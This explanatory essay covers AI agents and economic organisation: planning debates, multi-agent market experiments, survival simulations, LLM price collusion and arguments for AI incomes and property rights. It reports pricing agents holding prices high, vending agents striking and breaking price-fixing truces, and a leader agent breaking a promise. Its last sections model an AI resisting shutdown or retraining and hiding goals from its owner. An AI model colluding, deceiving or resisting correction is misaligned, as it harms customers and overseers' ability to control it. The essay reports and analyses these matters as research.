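If AI made management cheap enough, one organisation might in principle run the whole economy. Economists argued over a similar idea in the socialist calculation debate of the early twentieth century. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recount that debate in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* and ask whether AI changes the answer.

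Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not allocate resources efficiently. If the state owned every factory and machine, nobody would trade them, so they would have no real prices. Without those prices, planners could not tell which use of a machine was most valuable. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself and let producers and consumers respond to them. Hayek's 1945 argument about local knowledge was mainly an answer to Lange and Lerner.

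A planner could fail because it can't process all the information, because it can't obtain it, or because people have reasons to mislead it. AI affects each of these problems differently.

More computing power helps most with processing information. Even if every fact about a medium-sized business reached its head office, no human could take them all into account. An AI system might, but a world full of AI agents would also give a planner much more to keep track of.

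AI can also make some local knowledge easier to collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a shopkeeper once knew more than any distant executive about which customers loved peppermint ice cream. A retailer such as Walmart can now learn this from its sales records. Models can learn some of the unspoken skill of experts from transcripts of their work.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a company with a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café. A manager who owns her café can run it alone if talks with head office fail, so she has more reason to work at understanding her customers. Central ownership removes that option but lets head office run the two cafés together. The result depends on how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when head office controls both cafés instead of one (λ), and on the fraction of her effort's value that she could keep without head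 office (α).

The model divides profits according to what each group of people could produce on its own. Under its rules, head office's ownership gives the manager a stronger incentive when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

If she could keep a fifth of the value alone, α is 0.2, so central ownership is better when joint control makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership also improves head office's incentive, so it can be better even when λ is somewhat lower.

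This changes if each manager can't pass on what she knows. Head office gains nothing from owning a second café without the manager who understands it, and the company does better if the managers own the cafés. AI strengthens the case for head office ownership again by turning local knowledge into data that head office can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find that the early evidence mostly fits. They also worry that concentrated economic power would turn into political power.

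The third problem, that people mislead the planner, remains even if the planner has unlimited computing power. In the earlier example, two agents would gain $8 and $3 from an hour of compute. If the planner gives the hour to whichever agent claims to need it most, both will exaggerate. The planner could instead charge the winner the amount the loser said the hour was worth, but that would be an auction. The first agent would then do best to answer truthfully, and would get the hour and pay $3.

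An AI planner could learn what agents know by inspecting their code, memory and records directly. A company can do this with its own agents, but its competitors would refuse to let it inspect theirs. Central planning by AI is therefore much easier to imagine inside one company, even an enormous one, than across many independent owners. To plan for all those owners, an AI would need the power to force them to reveal what they know.

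### Economy of Minds

Several experiments from 2026 compare market rules with other ways of organising AI agents. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard and MIT, describes one of the most detailed. Its agents all run on the same language model but have different instructions and, in some tasks, different tools. At each step, every agent checks whether the situation matches its instructions, and the highest bidder among those that match takes the next action. That agent pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task.

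Suppose a planner bids $3, a solver bids $5 and a checker bids $6, and a correct answer earns $10. The planner pays $3 to the system and receives $5 from the solver, a profit of $2. The solver pays $5 and receives $6 from the checker. The checker pays $6 and collects $10. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses $6 while the others keep their profits. But a checker that keeps losing money soon goes bankrupt, and unless another agent is willing to pay for the solver's work, the solver starts losing money too. The payments gradually show which agents contribute to good answers.

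Agents also pay rent between tasks, and the system removes those that run out of money. It replaces them with slightly altered copies of the richest agents and corrected versions of failed ones.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, a group of agents that could write only short messages improved from 15.9 percent correct to a best result of 57.0 percent. The group's mean result was 43.9 percent, lower than the 51.9 percent scored by a single agent with the same model and no such limit.

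Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. This table gives the results on financial research questions, in percent correct.

| | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No altered copies of rich agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| Single agent with every tool | 45.0 | 45.0 |

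The test had 20 questions, so each was worth 5 percentage points. Removing the auction lowered the mean score by less than one question, while removing the corrected versions of failed agents lowered it by more than five questions. Most of the improvement on this test seems to have come from repeatedly replacing bad agents, which a manager with good records could also do.

The agents also have less freedom than traders in a real market because they don't choose their bids. Each newcomer gets a fixed bid slightly above its highest rival's, which guarantees it one chance to act. Qi and colleagues tried letting the models set their own bids, but the fixed rule worked better. Payments stop during the final test, when the bids only determine who acts.

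One result counts against the idea that a single capable agent would take over. When the researchers added a generalist with access to every tool, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to one agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. But these societies are small, with 10 to 17 agents according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), Harvard's own account of the project. It also reports that the team has yet to compare the system with a single model given the same amount of compute.

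### Bidding against a manager

In *Why Coase needs Hayek*, Rohit Krishnan (2026) tested managers more directly. Krishnan wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis, and tried three arrangements. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, a manager model split each task among three workers, had their answers criticised, and then revised them. In the third, three models bid for each task, a judge scored the winner's answer, and the system updated the models' reputations.

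| | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bidding | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |
| Single model | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Manager model | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |

The manager cost four times as much as the market and did slightly worse. However, much of the market's lead in reasoning came from one probability problem, which was solved only in the market runs. In coding, the single model did best, and no model took the job in 4 of the market's 15 runs.

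Krishnan thinks bidding helped partly because another model could try when the first one failed. A manager could also arrange a second attempt, without prices. The manager in his experiment divided up every task whether or not it needed dividing, so the results are mostly evidence that this style of management is expensive.

An earlier study, *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), makes a fairer comparison. It gave the same six models the same 50 software problems under the same time limit, and changed only how the work was assigned. The models solved 27 problems when a central router, a single model that read the problems, chose a worker for each, and 23 when a market assigned them. But the models had solved 29 in an earlier run of the same market, so the difference could easily be luck.

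The bids were poor because the models predicted their own success rates inaccurately. On a larger set of 93 problems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted it would solve 93 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted it would solve 63 percent, but each solved 81 percent. Gemini therefore won too many jobs in the market, including some that other models would have done better. When the researchers gave each model a summary of its own past results before it bid, the market solved 28 problems.

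Hayek's argument relies on the person on the spot knowing things the centre doesn't. Here, the centre's records were a better guide to the models than the models' own judgments of themselves. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may judge themselves better. Fradkin and Krishnan expect the best arrangement to have agents submit bids and a central system score how far to trust them.

Language models also have trouble with simpler markets, including the double auctions that Miller and Drexler relied on. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic experiments of this kind with language models. Prices settled more slowly than they do among people, or never settled, and goods were less likely to go to the traders who valued them most.

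Training may help agents coordinate by bidding. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents that had learned to bid for turns earned an average reward of 41.5 on an iron-pickaxe crafting task. The same agents earned 25.4 with the best of three other coordination methods. The comparison favours bidding, though, because the researchers had trained the agents to bid, while the other methods required no such training. However, *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) found that agents trained with one common method learned to bid too low as competition increased.

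### Coordination without prices or a manager

Agents can also organise themselves by talking. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared eight ways of coordinating language-model agents, from a central coordinator to full autonomy, over 25,000 tasks. Strong models did better when they could organise themselves than when the researchers gave them fixed roles, while models below a certain level of ability did better with the fixed roles. If this pattern holds, more capable agents may need less management, but they won't necessarily replace it with a market.

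METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents in an evaluation had joined a common effort by exchanging messages. This suggests that large groups of agents can work together without prices when they share an aim. The finding doesn't show whether prices would have worked better, or whether messages would be enough if the agents had different owners who all wanted the same compute.

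## What AI agents did in experiments where they had to earn or share resources

Most of the tests so far measured how well a group of agents got work done. Other experiments have given agents a balance that they can earn, lose or give away. In some, an agent stops running when its balance reaches zero, so these experiments show how agents treat each other when compute is short and how their behavior changes when it isn't.

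### Six agents and three jobs a day

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether agents would start to trade and organise without being told to. They built 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents that started out identical. Half the worlds used GPT models and half used DeepSeek models.

An agent starts with 38 units of energy. It uses 3 units a day plus 0.08 units each time it calls its model, and it leaves the world permanently if its energy reaches zero. New energy comes only from solving cybersecurity puzzles. There are three each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an agent earns the reward only if an automatic checker accepts its answer. Agents can also send messages, vote, stand for office and give energy to each other. A world lasts up to 25 days.

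In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents called their models about 23 times a day, which brought their living costs to nearly 5 units a day. An agent that earned nothing would last about eight days, and the average agent lasted 11. Solving all three puzzles would have earned 70 units a day, more than twice what six agents needed, but the agents solved only 62 puzzles across all 12 worlds. They earned about 15 units per puzzle, so most of the puzzles they solved must have been the easiest kind.

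Agents in these worlds made 86 voluntary transfers, totaling 135 units of energy. The average transfer was about 1.6 units, or half the fixed daily deduction. In 34 cases the recipient would not otherwise have had enough energy for the next day's deduction, and 30 of those recipients were still running after it. Some of the transfers were loans. Zhang and Shang found 18, counting a loan only if the agents' messages mentioned a debt and energy was returned within a day.

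Zhang and Shang also ran one world with no puzzles. Its agents could still talk, transfer energy and elect a leader, who chose packs of public resources for the group. The agents sent 83 messages but made no transfers. Zhang and Shang conclude that balances, elections and a way to transfer energy were not enough to produce exchange in this world without productive work.

One world is weak evidence that work matters, especially since 2 of the 12 worlds with puzzles also had no transfers. The agents in the extra world also had little reason to help each other. All six stopped because they used up a separate allowance of model calls. They still had energy left, so a gift of energy would not have kept any of them running.

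### Who hands out the work

Agents in every world of the main experiment elected a leader. In six worlds, the leader decided which agents got the day's puzzles. In the other six, the leader had no power and the system assigned puzzles at random. The campaigns and votes worked the same way in both, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting the leader assign puzzles.

Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for the number of puzzles each agent had received so far and one for the energy it held. This average was 0.085 higher in worlds where the leader controlled the work. Random assignment alone would produce a difference at least this large 2.5 percent of the time, exactly the limit the researchers had set in advance. The table compares the worlds with a powerful leader to those with a powerless one.

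| Difference with a powerful leader | GPT | DeepSeek | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in puzzles received (Gini) | +0.015 | +0.025 | +0.020 |
| Inequality in energy held (Gini) | +0.230 | +0.069 | +0.149 |
| Leader's assignment of work to itself | +0.434 | +0.145 | +0.290 |
| Days when nobody received work | −3.3 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| Longest run of days without work for one agent | −1.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |

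Leaders favoured themselves, but they also handed out work on more days and kept agents from sitting idle for as long. The number of puzzles each agent received became only slightly more unequal. Nearly all the extra inequality was in energy, perhaps because leaders took puzzles they expected to solve. The way energy was measured may also contribute, because an agent that has stopped is counted as having no energy, so the inequality coefficient rises when some agents outlast others.

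Candidates could also offer voters work, because the winner would control who got it. In one world, an agent promised another a puzzle and first choice of category in return for its support. The candidate won but gave the day's three puzzles to other agents. It later wrote "I made you a promise and I broke it" to the agent it had left out.

Zhang and Shang checked messages that seemed to promise work against the system's records. A simple text search found 169 apparent promises across the experiments, but many were requests or hypothetical remarks, and only 54 met their definition. Judging the agents by their conversation alone would have made deal-making look about three times as common as it was.

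### When running out no longer mattered

In 12 more worlds, the researchers changed one feature of the powerful-leader design at a time and compared each with a matched original. In four, they deleted the instruction to survive. All the agents still ran out of energy, and they helped each other about as often as before. In another four, the researchers replaced political words with neutral symbols, and agents competed just as hard to become leader. The wording of the prompts seems to have mattered less than the rules.

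In the last four worlds, the system still displayed each agent's energy and let agents transfer it, but an agent at zero now carried on as normal.

| | Matched worlds | Energy no longer mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 41 | 1 |
| Transfers that kept an agent running | 12 | 0 |
| Promises of work | 9 | 36 |
| Votes exchanged for work | 2 | 5 |
| Longest run of days without work, average | 4.0 | 7.75 |

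All 24 agents kept running until the last day. They almost stopped giving energy away, presumably because none of them needed it any more. The puzzles had also lost their practical value, since energy was their only reward, yet the agents held 89 contested elections over who would assign them. The agents may have treated the displayed balance as a score.

Two GPT worlds accounted for 39 of the 40 lost transfers, and two DeepSeek worlds accounted for all of the increase in promises. The agents also ran for much longer than those in the main experiment, so they had more elections in which to make promises.

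These worlds only loosely resemble a test of guaranteed survival, and Zhang and Shang do not compare them to an income. The agents received no payment, and their energy no longer had any use. A closer test would keep all the charges and give each agent about 5 units of energy a day, enough to cover its usual living needs. The agent could still work for more energy and use it to think more.

The experiment suggests that a guaranteed minimum would replace some of the help agents give each other in emergencies. It also gives reason to doubt that the guarantee would end rivalry over work.

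### Agents that paid for every token

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) ties agents' survival more closely to how much energy they use to think. Five agents, each running on a different model, spend up to 30 rounds answering multiple-choice questions for rewards of 200, 500 or 800 units of energy. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down, but it can start again if another agent donates some.

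Agents pay for each token they write, and larger models pay more:

cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

Three of the models had 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) each. The two larger ones had 8 and 9 billion, which is still very small by 2026 standards. Writing 10,000 tokens uses 300 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 450 units for one with 9 billion.

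The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own energy in one version and the group's total energy in the other. They ran both versions five times.

| | Three smaller models | 8 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds active, own goal | 30 each | 14.0 | 5.2 |
| Rounds active, shared goal | 23.8 to 30 | 19.2 | 10.4 |
| Energy earned per unit spent, own goal | 1.13 to 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
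| Energy earned per unit spent, shared goal | 0.71 to 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Donations received in five runs, shared goal | 3 at most | 28 | 31 |

The larger models shut down early mostly because they wrote more. Under the selfish goal, the 9-billion-parameter model spent 451 units a round, or about 10,000 tokens, while the smaller models wrote 3,500 to 4,700 tokens. When the researchers charged every model the same price per token, all five stayed active for all 30 rounds.

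With the selfish goal, no agent donated in the basic version, and donations made up at most about 1 percent of any agent's actions in the variants. With the shared goal, the smaller models repeatedly restarted the larger ones. One of the smaller models, Google's Gemma, used 29 percent of its actions to donate and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs.

This generosity probably hurt the group. The 9-billion-parameter model earned back only 36 units for every 100 it used, so most of the energy given to it was lost. On these averages, agents told to maximise the group's total would have done better to leave it switched off.

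Donations also stopped under both goals when the charge per token was the same for all models. This version is closer to a comfortable income than the worlds where energy was useless, because the agents still needed energy but none ran short. Agents with a shared goal apparently gave to rescue others rather than to even out balances among agents that were all still running.

Selfish agents rarely attacked each other. In a variant where an agent could spend 10 units to cancel the reward for any question, only one agent did so, four times. Sabotage also used up the agent's turn. But when agents recommended actions to each other at the start of a round, the selfish ones more often recommended the same question to several others, which would split the reward. They sometimes asked for donations too.

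These recommendations were still useful. Without them, agents chose the same question 21 times per run under either goal, up from 13 under the selfish goal and 9 under the shared one. So even competing agents could avoid some wasteful overlap by talking, without prices or a manager.

### A town where the money stopped moving

An income can keep an economy going only if recipients spend it. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) tested this with a cash grant in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* In their experiment, 100 agents played residents of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, who worked shifts, bought food and in some cases owned businesses. The agents did not pay for their own compute, so how much money they had did not affect how much they could think.

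After the first simulated day, 20 randomly chosen residents received 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of what the median resident owned. They still held 96.7 percent of the grant when the run ended 311 simulated hours later, whereas people typically spend between 20 and 50 percent of a windfall. Recipients spent an average of 2,096 rupees after the grant and other residents spent 1,896, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers repeated the experiment nine times.

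Regmi and colleagues describe the agents as savers, but 13 days is a short time, and the human figures often cover several months. The residents may also have had little to buy. An agent that paid for its own compute would have to spend money to decide what to do, so it could not leave a grant untouched for long without other income. The grant was also a one-time payment, and economists generally expect people to spend more of an income rise they believe will last.

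The agents were just as passive when selling. When the researchers raised the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages barely moved. Owners changed only about 0.3 percent of their 3,981 menu prices. In a typical run, agents used the price-setting tool for about 18 of 28,000 actions. Hayek's argument for markets depends on prices rising with demand, but almost no agents raised them. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners they could pay more when a shift sells out might help, but they did not test this.

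Residents' wealth rankings shifted slowly, so a two-week experiment would have made them look nearly fixed. After two weeks, the correlation between the first and last rankings was 0.96, where 1 would mean no change. It fell to 0.83 in runs of 12 weeks and 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks.

### Bidding for jobs

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) built a simulated freelancing site called AI-Work for *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up the chance to earn income so it can train a skill. Clients choose among bidders by price and reputation.

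In one experiment, eight language models bid against two fixed-rule programs for clients' work over 100 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15 percent, by bidding low, with winning bids that averaged 55 percent of the client's budget. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick won 3.7 percent, less than the 5.2 percent won by the program that always bid 80 percent of the budget.

When the site published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut each other, and winning bids late in the experiment fell from 71 to 61 percent of the budget. Agents also tended to train less, though this depended on how the reputation system worked. When pay depended on quality, agents tended to train more, and clients' average benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale.

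AI-Work has no compute costs, so its agents can cut their prices without ever making a loss on a job. A real agent could not bid below the cost of its own tokens for long without a subsidy. A fixed income could provide one. It would keep weaker agents in the market and might also let them sell work for less than it cost to produce.

When agents could do many jobs at once and there was only one type of job, incomes became very unequal. The Gini coefficient was 0.70, because a few agents with good reputations took most of the work. With 64 types of job, it fell to 0.24, because agents could build reputations in different niches. The agents in this test acted at random and did not use language models, so the market's rules caused the concentration rather than clever strategies.

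Agents running on the same model also earned different amounts. When all of them ran on GPT-5, those prompted to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead each won 14.3 percent of the market, while those given a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt each won 9.7 percent.

### Keeping prices high together

Agents that sell things can also earn more by competing less. The pricing algorithms that Hadfield and Koh reviewed often learned to do this, and recent experiments show that language models can too.

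Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Each seller can gain by slightly undercutting the other, so in theory the price should fall nearly to cost. Most of the standard learning algorithms they tested ended up pricing close to cost.

Language models kept prices well above cost only in some set-ups. They could do so when they chose a price every period and saw the full record of past prices, including their rival's. When they received a summary of their own results and revised their pricing once every 25 periods, prices fell close to cost. Further tests in a market with slightly different products suggested that the information agents received mattered most. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history lowered prices more than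 any other single change, while prices stayed high when agents gave them in a different form.

The agents' written reasoning suggests how this worked. Those with full histories often reasoned that undercutting the rival could lead it to lower its own prices later, so they sometimes passed up price cuts that would have raised their profits immediately. One of them competed against a program that raised its price a step after every period with a sale and lowered it a step after every period without one. From the third period on, the agent matched the program's price. The two shared the customers, so the program kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum in period 21.

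Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law, and these sellers never communicated. Their full-history set-up follows an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), that experiment tested whether language models would reach high prices without being told to collude.

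High prices did not last against every opponent. One learning algorithm that tracked its rival's prices set its own a step or two below the language model's and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods, the model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell.

Agents that can talk to each other may make explicit agreements, though they don't necessarily keep them. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and email each other under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed.

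Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, GPT two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate US antitrust law, but it later moved toward similar arrangements. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

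Customers benefit when agents break a price truce, because prices fall. Silent coordination is harder to deal with, since there is no agreement to break and no email for a regulator to find. It would also reduce what any income paid in money could buy. If agents selling compute held its price at twice the competitive level, the same payment would buy half as much compute.

### Small models, few runs and prompted goals

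The choice of model may affect these results more than the factors the researchers set out to study. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in their town, median wealth fell by 23 percent and residents moved between wealth groups 62 percent more often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, although they tested this in only six pairs of runs. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, a powerful leader raised inequality more than twice as much among GPT agents as among DeepSeek agents.

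Chance could also explain much of what these experiments found. In *The Energy Society*, the 8-billion-parameter model lasted an average of 14 rounds under the selfish goal, with a standard deviation of 9.5 rounds across five runs. Hansen and colleagues present their findings as possible patterns for larger studies to check. Apart from the labour-market study, the experiments on earning and sharing are reported in preprints.

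Only the vending contest used leading models from the summer of 2026. The models in *The Energy Society* were small enough to run on a good laptop, and the labour market experiment used models from 2025. Newer agents may spend, save and bargain differently, and may be better at keeping prices high.

The researchers' prompts and experimental designs also produced much of the behaviour they observed. The prompts for agents that donated and agents that didn't differed by a single sentence. Zhang and Shang gave their agents no strategy, but they did give them elections to contest and a tool for transferring energy. Language models are trained on many stories about people who campaign for office and help neighbours in trouble, so the agents may have been imitating those stories.

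The agents also did not act on behalf of any person or company. A company whose agent ran short of compute could top up the agent's balance, switch it off or replace it with a cheaper model, and would probably do so long before the agent had to ask a rival for help. The experiments are therefore most informative about agents that hold their own resources, which few agents do today. None of the experiments was designed to test an equal, regular payment to every agent.

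## The case for giving AI agents equal incomes

The case for equal incomes rests mainly on theory, because no experiments have tested the idea directly. It is strongest for agents that represent people, because paying those agents equally treats their users equally.

### Dworkin's auction

In 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a fair way to divide resources. In his example, shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island must divide everything on it. Each receives the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer suggests a price for every item and adjusts the prices until everything sells, and anyone who dislikes the result can ask for another round. The final division must pass what Dworkin called the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own.

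Giving everyone an identical bundle would also pass this test, but Dworkin thought it could still be unfair. Suppose someone trades everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then hands out equal portions. A survivor who hates both envies nobody but still has good reason to complain. In an auction, that survivor's tastes affect prices as much as anyone else's.

Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. Every user would start with the same amount of agent currency, and their agents would bid for a shared pool of compute, private datasets, specialised tools and priority slots for urgent tasks. The agents themselves would not be for sale. An agent would bid more for what its user cared about most, and might need the user's approval for a high bid. Users could end up with very different resources, but the differences would come from what they wanted, not from how much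 money they started with.

### Why equal budgets can beat equal shares

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents have to divide 10 units of compute and 10 units of data. Ana's agent runs simulations, so each unit of compute is worth 3 to her and each unit of data is worth 1. Ben's agent searches old records, so his values are reversed.

If each agent gets half of everything, Ana's 5 units of compute are worth 15 and her 5 units of data are worth 5, for a total of 20. Ben also gets 20. If each agent instead has a budget of 100 and each unit costs 10, Ana's agent buys all the compute and Ben's buys all the data, so each user gets 30.

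Economists call this outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Hal Varian analysed its fairness in 1974. No agent envies another's bundle, because it had the same budget and could have bought that bundle instead. Each agent also does at least as well as it would with an equal share of every good. If every good sells and every agent spends its whole budget, the total price of the goods equals the sum of the budgets. An equal share of every good therefore costs one budget, so any agent that prefers that share can buy it.

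The equal budgets matter because unequal ones can leave one person preferring the other's bundle. If Ana's agent had 180 and Ben's had 20, compute would cost 15 and data 5. Ana would get a bundle worth 36 to her, while Ben would get one worth only 12 to him and would much prefer Ana's.

Equal budgets help less when people want the same things. Suppose Ben now also prefers compute, valuing it at 2 per unit and data at 1. The price of compute rises to about 13.3 and the price of data falls to about 6.7. Ana's agent buys 7.5 units of compute, and Ben's buys the other 2.5 units and all the data.

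| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Equal budgets | 22.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| All compute to Ana, all data to Ben | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Ben neither gains nor loses from the market this time. A planner who cared only about the total would give Ana all the compute. The market's total is 2.5 lower than the planner's, a loss that economists call the price of fairness.

### What the auction assumes

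These results depend on goods that agents can divide as finely as they like. Suppose two agents with budgets of 100 both want the only delivery robot in a building. At any price up to 100, both try to buy it, and at any higher price neither can. In 2011, Eric Budish proposed solving this problem by making the budgets very slightly unequal. If one agent has 101 and the other has 99, only the first can afford the robot at a price of 100. Business schools have used his method to assign places on popular courses.

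The agents also have to bid honestly. In the original example, Ana's agent could claim that data was worth twice as much to her as compute. Data would then cost about 13.3 and compute about 6.7. Her agent could buy all the compute and have enough money left for 2.5 units of data, giving her a total value of 32.5. Ben's total would drop from 30 to 22.5. With thousands of users, a single agent's claims would barely move prices, so an agent would gain very little by lying.

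Equal budgets don't make up for differences in agents' abilities, since a more capable agent may bid more cleverly. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other way to get their share. The scheme also has to give each person exactly one budget, which is easier to ensure than one budget per agent when agents can copy themselves.

These problems affect how well an equal allowance would work, but they don't undermine the reason for it, which is that the users are people with equal claims on a shared resource. That reason doesn't apply when the agents all work for one company.

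### Equal budgets for agents that work as tools

A company might still give its agents equal budgets because it doesn't know which of them needs more. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a system of spending limits for teams of agents. It cites a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

In one system, a coordinator reserves about 10 to 15 percent of the budget and divides the rest among the agents. It splits this money equally unless it has estimates of how difficult the tasks are, in which case it can divide the money in proportion to difficulty. Agents can also request what they need, up to a cap that stops them from claiming too much.

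Suppose three agents share 100,000 tokens and the coordinator keeps 10,000 in reserve. An equal split starts each agent with 30,000. If the coordinator thinks the difficulty of their tasks is in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, it starts the agents with 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 instead. An agent that finishes early returns its unused tokens to the pool, where other agents can use them.

The economist Abba Lerner made a similar argument about people in 1944. If each extra dollar benefits a person less than the one before, and nobody knows who would benefit most, dividing money equally gives the highest expected total benefit.

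The same reasoning works for tokens. Suppose a company divides 100 blocks of tokens between two agents, and each agent's output grows with the square root of its share. One agent's task is twice as valuable as the other's. A coordinator that knows which task is more valuable does best by giving it 80 blocks, which produces a total value of 22.4. A coordinator that guesses, and is right half the time, averages 20.1 with the same split. An equal division always produces 21.2, so it is the better choice when the coordinator can't tell which task is more valuable.

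This argument fails when a task is worthless until the agent finishes it. If each of the three agents in the earlier example needed 40,000 tokens to finish, equal shares of 30,000 would leave all three tasks incomplete. If the coordinator gave one agent nothing, the other two could finish.

Ye and Tan's experiments provide more evidence for limiting agents' budgets than for making them equal, because they did not compare equal budgets with proportional ones. On 70 programming problems, agents with a token budget and at most three rounds of revision used an average of 3,461 tokens. Agents with no token budget and up to six rounds used an average of 34,606. The agents with a budget solved 52.9 percent of the problems, and those without one solved 60.0 percent. Ye and Tan report that this difference was not statistically significant, but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss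 of that size.

There is less reason to ignore an agent's performance once it has done its work. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recommends paying agents for performance, which would require developers to tie AI pricing more closely to their evaluations. Customers currently pay for tokens whether or not the answer is any good. A company could combine equal incomes with performance pay by giving every agent the same budget to attempt a task and basing any further pay on results.

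### An income as a reason to cooperate

The arguments above are about AIs that represent users or serve as companies' tools, so they don't apply to an AI with its own income, which would do neither. The best-developed argument for letting AIs earn and own things is that it would make people safer.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine AIs that are about as capable as people and have some goals that people don't share. The company that owns such an AI has good reason to retrain it or switch it off. The AI expects this, so it has good reason to resist. The table shows their model of the conflict, with invented numbers for how well each side does. Shutting the AI down counts as an attack by humans.

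| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threats of punishment don't help because the AI already expects to be shut down.

Humans might try to prevent conflict by granting the AI some protections, such as a right not to be deleted, while still making it work for them. Salib and Goldstein doubt that this arrangement would hold. The AI would rather fight unless it gets more than 1,000, and humans would rather leave the AI alone unless they keep more than 3,000. If there is 5,000 to divide, humans can give up 1,500 and keep 3,500. But if there is only 3,999, no division satisfies both sides. Humans would also be tempted to take the protections back later, since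 every improvement for the AI leaves them with less.

A fixed income funded by humans would face the same difficulties. It would be a transfer to the AI, which would have to trust humans to keep paying.

Salib and Goldstein prefer to let AIs trade. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for compute that it could use however it liked. Both sides would gain, so neither would have to be generous. For such deals to work, the AI would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harmed it, because otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned.

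In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 from each trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Some evidence from people also suggests that trade encourages peace. In a randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

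However, the calculation treats a trade in the distant future as if it were worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that relaxing this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if both sides are extremely patient. If *d* is the value of the next trade relative to the current one, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / (1 − *d*)

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With a one-in-a-thousand chance that the relationship ends after each trade, all future trade would be worth 3,000, and a surprise attack would be worth more. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but an AI that expects its owner to replace it within months has much less to gain from long-term trade than in the model.

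Even if both sides are patient, peace depends on trust. If the AI expects humans to attack, its best response is still to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think giving the AI legal rights could help by showing it that humans intend to cooperate.

### Would an AI keep to the bargain?

Other supporters of AI property rights argue that an AI with no legal way to pursue its goals has a strong reason to hide them. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible could buy them openly if it had money, but otherwise it might have to deceive its owner or steal. These supporters also think the policy would cost little if AIs turned out to share human goals, because such AIs could give their income away.

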